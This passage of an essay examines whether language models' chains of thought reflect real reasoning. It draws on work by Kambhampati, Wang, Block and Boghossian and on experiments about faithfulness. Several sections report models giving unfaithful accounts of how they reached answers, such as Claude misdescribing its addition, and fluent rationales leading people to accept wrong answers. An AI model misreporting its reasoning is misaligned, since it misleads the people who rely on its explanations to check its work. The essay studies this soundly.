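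Part of the difference may follow from how he defined the cues. In one passage, he says he scored them against the label the simple classifier chose, which may differ from DeepSeek-R1's. Suppose the classifier correctly calls a review positive, and DeepSeek-R1 wrongly calls it negative because the reviewer found the middle section dull. "Dull" then counts as a contradicting cue, even though it supports DeepSeek-R1's answer. Wrong answers would tend to have more "contradicting" cues just because they disagree with a classifier that is usually right. In another passage, though, he defines the cues by "the predicted label" without saying whose prediction he means.

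Another experiment on the news stories suggests that the cues do affect the model. Removing the contradicting cues raised its accuracy to 87.7%, compared with 85.4% when Patil removed random ones. Removing the supporting cues lowered it only slightly, to 84.8%. But a model that chose a label first and then searched the text for words to justify it could mention the same cues. Patil acknowledges that his measure doesn't directly test faithfulness.

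The difference is also hard to use in practice, because you would need a classifier trained on labelled examples of the same task. That classifier would already give you a second opinion on the answer.

### Retrieval that resembles reasoning

Models could also write good rationales by *approximate retrieval*, a term Subbarao Kambhampati uses in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024). He contrasts this with a database, which returns exactly what it stores. A language model reconstructs text word by word from patterns in its training data, so it mixes material from different places and can produce text that nobody has written before. He thinks this explains both its apparent creativity and its false statements.

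He compares the problem of detecting whether a model has retrieved an answer to a famous interview question, "Why are manhole covers round?" The first candidates to hear it may have had to think. Now a candidate who answers well has probably studied a list of interview questions, and a language model has had far more opportunity to study than any candidate.

His group tried to separate the two with planning problems, such as rearranging stacks of blocks. GPT-4 solved about 30% of the block problems. When the researchers disguised the names of the objects and actions, its accuracy fell sharply, although ordinary planning programs had no trouble. The rules were the same, so a system that worked from them should have done about as well.

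GPT-4 is now an old model, and the group's description soon became less definite. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) discusses OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, under the heading "From Approximate Retrieval to Approximate Reasoning". It calls o1 and its smaller version impressive overall but far from robust. In 2026, Kambhampati told Quanta Magazine that his working hypothesis was still that reasoning models do approximate retrieval, which he placed between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching.

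One of Kambhampati's reasons is that describing each step of a solution before giving it is "a much harder task than just guessing the solution". That may be true of easy questions, but it doesn't fit well with the algebra problems that Lanham and colleagues used, where the model was usually wrong unless it wrote something first. Kambhampati can reply that the text works as a cue, like words you mumble to jog your memory. If so, the exact content of the steps shouldn't matter much, but it mattered a great deal in Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane's experiment with invented names.

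The results from disguised problems have also become less striking. Recent coding models kept roughly three quarters or more of their successes when researchers disguised the names and layout of the code. This is weaker evidence of retrieval than GPT-4's collapse on disguised block-stacking problems, but it doesn't refute the retrieval hypothesis, because fixing code is a different task.

More basically, it is unclear what would count against the hypothesis. If approximate retrieval includes recalling a general method and applying it correctly to new facts, a model that does this is also reasoning under the working definition. The two descriptions conflict only if retrieval predicts failures that reasoning doesn't, such as naming the thorn as the cause when the hole is on the other side of the wheel.

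### Whether to call the text a thought

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues argue in *Position* (2025) that researchers should call the text a model writes before its answer "intermediate tokens" rather than a "reasoning trace" or "thinking". They think the familiar names make people trust the text too much and lead researchers to study it in unproductive ways. DeepSeek, for instance, presented its R1 model's writing "aha" in the middle of a problem as a striking result. A person who says "aha" has usually just realised something, but the model may have written it because people often do at that point in a solution.

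Much of their evidence comes from their own experiments. The maze models that learned from swapped records, described earlier, did well, and so did those that learned from correct ones. Models that learned from a mixture of the two did worse, which suggests that a consistent pattern in the training text may have helped more than its meaning. In another experiment, the researchers trained existing language models to answer questions, pairing right answers with either correct or incorrect intermediate steps. The models trained on incorrect steps did better.

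The length of the text can also mislead. A model trained on complicated mazes often wrote extremely long records when researchers gave it a space with no walls, and it failed to find the path. A reader who took length as a sign of effort would have thought the problem was hard.

As an alternative, they suggest that the text works like an addition to the prompt. For a task $T$, there may be some extra text $A$ that makes a correct answer likelier:

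$$P(\text{the model solves } T \text{ given } T + A) > P(\text{the model solves } T \text{ given } T)$$

Training would teach the model to write an $A$ that helps. The formula doesn't require $A$ to make sense to a person, and the researchers say they are only speculating. The formula also allows sensible text, since a correct intermediate result, such as the name of Grunkum's teacher, also makes the right answer more likely.

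Kambhampati and colleagues accept that some passages may look like reasoning to a reader, but they think the resemblance "may be accidental". "Accidental" seems too strong for models that learned from vast amounts of human explanation, where the steps usually lead to the conclusion. Their worry about training that rewards only the final answer is more convincing, because such training does not reward readable text.

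They cite a study by their own group in which people saw a model's answers, some with the intermediate text or a summary of it, and couldn't check the answers themselves. The text and the summaries made people more likely to accept the answers, including wrong ones. Feeling persuaded by a fluent rationale is therefore weak evidence that the answer is right.

They recommend basing trust on verification of the solution itself, which is good advice wherever someone can verify it reliably. When a patch has incomplete tests, though, the rationale may be the best guide to what to test next. Their argument also concerns only the raw text, which they distinguish from explanations written afterwards, so it doesn't directly address the tidy paragraph someone gets when they ask how a fix works.

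The dispute over names is older than language models. In 1976, the computer scientist Drew McDermott, quoted in Quanta Magazine, complained about researchers naming part of a program "UNDERSTAND". He suggested they call it "G0034" and see whether they could still convince anyone that it implemented some part of understanding. Giving chains of thought a similarly neutral name would not change the evidence about them.

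### Results, reasons and reliability

Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI, by contrast, told Quanta Magazine that "the model is reasoning like a human would", and that discussing what models can do is more productive than objecting to how they do it. His best evidence is the solution to the unit distance problem, which a model that does more than recall would be much more likely to produce than one that only recalls.

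But this evidence comes from the proof itself, and it would be almost as strong if the model had printed nothing else. A proof is unusual because it is both the answer and an explanation of why the answer is true, and mathematicians can check each step. Most fixes for tyres and software don't come with an explanation that can be checked this way.

The solution is also weak evidence that the model reasoned "like a human would", because you would expect the same solution from a model that reasoned in some other way. The original chain of thought might help to show how the model reasoned, but OpenAI has published only a rewritten summary.

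Melanie Mitchell agrees that training models to write chains of thought improves their results, but says the text isn't necessarily faithful and much of it isn't even useful. She thinks how much this matters depends on the use. Researchers use predictions from AlphaFold, Google's program for predicting protein structures, even though it gives no rationale. But she also wants "the right answer for the right reason, so you can trust these things", including in fields where nobody can easily verify the answer.

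The shortcuts in her visual puzzles show why, because a model that chose by colour could score perfectly with no sign of when it would fail. Someone who accepts a patch because it passed incomplete tests is in a similar position.

Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google, wants a system to apply an algorithm reliably "regardless of whether you call [it] reasoning or not". This standard avoids a dispute over the word "reasoning", and researchers can test whether a model meets it with longer or less familiar cases. It suits the Tower of Hanoi, which has a well-known algorithm. There is often no fixed algorithm for diagnosing a fault, but a tester can still check whether the diagnosis changes when the facts change.

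Mitchell's concern seems the most relevant to someone judging a fix, and Linzen's standard seems the easiest to apply. Neither contradicts Bubeck's claim, which Kambhampati also accepts, that the models achieve impressive things.

### Giving credit for a rationale

In *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, Wang (2026) proposes a way to decide how much credit a rationale deserves when a model is used to explain why people make the choices they do. Wang separates predicting a choice, writing a believable reason for it, and explaining what actually produced it. Wang thinks current models often deserve credit for the first two and sometimes for suggesting explanations worth testing, but not yet for explaining decisions.

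Suppose someone refuses a coin toss that would win them £110 or lose them £100. A model correctly predicts the refusal and attributes it to loss aversion, the tendency to feel losses more strongly than equal gains. That reason is plausible, but a general dislike of risk would also lead the person to refuse.

To tell loss aversion from a general dislike of risk, a researcher could give the person £100 and let them either keep it or toss a coin for £210 or nothing. Every outcome is £100 higher than in the original choice, so neither result of the toss leaves the person worse off than they were before receiving the money. If the person now accepts the toss, loss aversion looks like the better explanation. If they still refuse, a general dislike of risk may be enough to explain it, although they might already think of the £100 as theirs to lose.

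Wang asks researchers to state exactly what an explanation is meant to identify, test it with evidence suited to that target, and limit their claims to the setting they tested. Wang also asks them to compare the explanation with alternatives that could sound just as good, such as one from a "narrator" that is given the person's choice and then writes a reason for it.

This comparison would work well for fixes too. A tester could show a second model the problem and the finished fix, but not the first model's rationale, and ask it to explain how the fix works. If graders can't tell the two rationales apart, the first one is little evidence of how the first model found the fix, since a model that didn't find it could write a similar one. Both rationales might still be correct, which may be all the owner of the tyre needs.

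Wang's standard is stricter because the paper is about what happened in a person's mind. A model's chain of thought could faithfully describe how the model predicted a person's choice and still be wrong about why the person made it. An explanation about a tyre is easier to check because the owner can look at the tyre.

### Whether the inner process matters

The philosopher Ned Block argues in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it, a view called *psychologism*. On this view, two systems could behave identically in every possible situation while only one of them was intelligent. A model's inner workings would therefore matter even if it answered every question about a tyre correctly, including questions with changed facts.

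Block argues against a view inspired by Alan Turing's test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He first removes the judge, because people are too easy to fool. A program from the 1960s imitated a psychiatrist by picking out words such as "father" and replying with stock questions, and its inventor's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. Block's improved version of the view defines conversational intelligence as being disposed to reply sensibly to anything anyone might say.

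He then describes a machine that meets this kind of standard but isn't intelligent. It looks up what to say next in an enormous stored list of sensible conversations. If the owner moved the hole to the other side of the wheel, the machine would find the entry for that conversation and give the right answer. It wouldn't have worked anything out, although the people who wrote the list presumably would have.

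*Behaviorism and psychologism* replies that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner process, shows it to be unintelligent. But Block's example still seems to show that correct answers to changed problems can't prove reasoning by themselves. The working definition requires the model to reach its conclusion through steps that depend on the facts, and looking up a finished reply doesn't involve such steps.

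Block's machine shows that a system could succeed without reasoning, but not that this is likely. Twenty yes-or-no facts about a tyre can combine in more than a million ways, and each further fact doubles the number. No one could write a list that covered every conversation about tyres, let alone conversations on every subject. A system that keeps giving the right answers to unfamiliar combinations is therefore much more likely to be using some general method than a list.

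Block's view doesn't require a machine to think as people do. He imagines Martians who write for our journals and enjoy our films, but whose minds work very differently from ours. Denying that they were intelligent, he says, would be "crude human chauvinism". Similarly, Claude's unusual method of adding 36 and 59 doesn't show that it wasn't adding. The method still matters, because it might fail in different cases from the method Claude described.

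### Taking the premises to support the conclusion

Boghossian (2014) sets a more demanding standard for inference, which he understands as reasoning with beliefs. According to his *Taking Condition*, a thinker must take the premises to support the conclusion and must draw it for that reason.

The condition is meant to exclude cases where one belief merely causes another. Suppose the thorn in the tyre reminds the owner of the roses by the back gate, and the owner suddenly feels sure that the gate is open. The belief about the thorn caused the belief about the gate, but the owner didn't infer one from the other. The owner does make an inference if they see that the hole lines up with the thorn and conclude that the thorn made it.

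A model can easily write words that express an inference, such as "the hole lines up with the thorn, so the thorn made it". The word "so" presents one fact as support for another. It doesn't show that the model reached its conclusion for that reason, because the model might have blamed the thorn wherever the hole was. Boghossian (2018) distinguishes inference from argument in *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference*. The distinction is useful here because a rationale can contain a sound argument that the model didn't use to reach its conclusion.

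Other philosophers think the condition is too demanding, even for people. One problem is a regress. If taking the premises to support the conclusion is a further belief that the thinker has to reason from, they must also take that belief to support the conclusion, and so on without end. Wright (2012) agrees with Boghossian that supposing the process is unconscious won't help as long as philosophers keep the condition, and concludes that they should drop it. Smithies argues in *Inference Without the Taking Condition* that the condition can't account for all the knowledge that people ordinarily seem to gain by inference.

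In *Inferential Transitions*, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017) offer a weaker version, in which a system can implicitly take its premises to support a conclusion if rules built into its architecture guide it from one to the other. This account might be applied to language models, though it describes transitions between mental representations with a language-like structure. When Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane replaced a model's internal activity for one name with that for another, the answer usually changed to the name that followed from the replacement, as if a rule connected them. Whether a language model has representations with a language-like structure, and whether the patterns it learns in training count as built-in rules, are open questions.

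Boghossian is concerned with reasoning in which a person is aware, or can become aware, of why they move from some beliefs to others. If inference requires this, a rationale is almost no evidence of it, because a model without any awareness could learn to write the same text from human examples. On the weaker account, experiments on the network's internals could provide some evidence of inference, but the text alone still couldn't provide much.

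### People misreport their reasons too

One reply is that people aren't very good at explaining their own thinking either. Wang cites a 1977 paper by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson for the finding that people may lack direct access to the processes behind their judgements. Wang also cites a later experiment in which researchers secretly switched the results of people's choices, and people gave convincing reasons for choices they hadn't made. If we accept that people reason despite this, it may seem unfair to hold misleading rationales against models.

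Contrary to a common argument, a model's inaccurate account of how it reached an answer doesn't show that it failed to reason. The same is true of people. A mechanic might solve a difficult problem by careful elimination and later remember solving it on a hunch. Likewise, Claude's false account of how it added 36 and 59 is poor evidence that it only recalled the answer.

If people often give convincing but false reasons for what they did, a convincing reason is weaker evidence about people than we usually assume. That doesn't make a model's rationales good evidence of reasoning. Wang makes a similar point against those who defend models by comparing them with people. Psychologists treat people's reports about their own thinking as data whose value depends on how researchers obtained them, not as a direct view of the causes.

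Nisbett and Wilson's finding concerns people's accounts of their own minds. A mechanic who says that the thorn pierced the tube is describing the tyre, and can be right without any insight into their own thinking. The comparison with people therefore bears on whether a rationale is faithful to the reasoning behind an answer, but it is no reason to excuse a rationale that is wrong about the tyre.

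The same explanation can also be better evidence of reasoning from one speaker than from another. Suppose an apprentice who has never read a repair guide looks at the tube and says that a spoke end must have made the hole, because the hole faces the wheel. The apprentice probably worked this out, since they couldn't have recalled it from a guide. The same explanation would be much weaker evidence from an apprentice who had memorised the guide, even if both were equally bad at describing how they think. A language model has usually read the guide, so its explanation should count for about as much as the second apprentice's until someone asks about a tyre that the guide doesn't cover.
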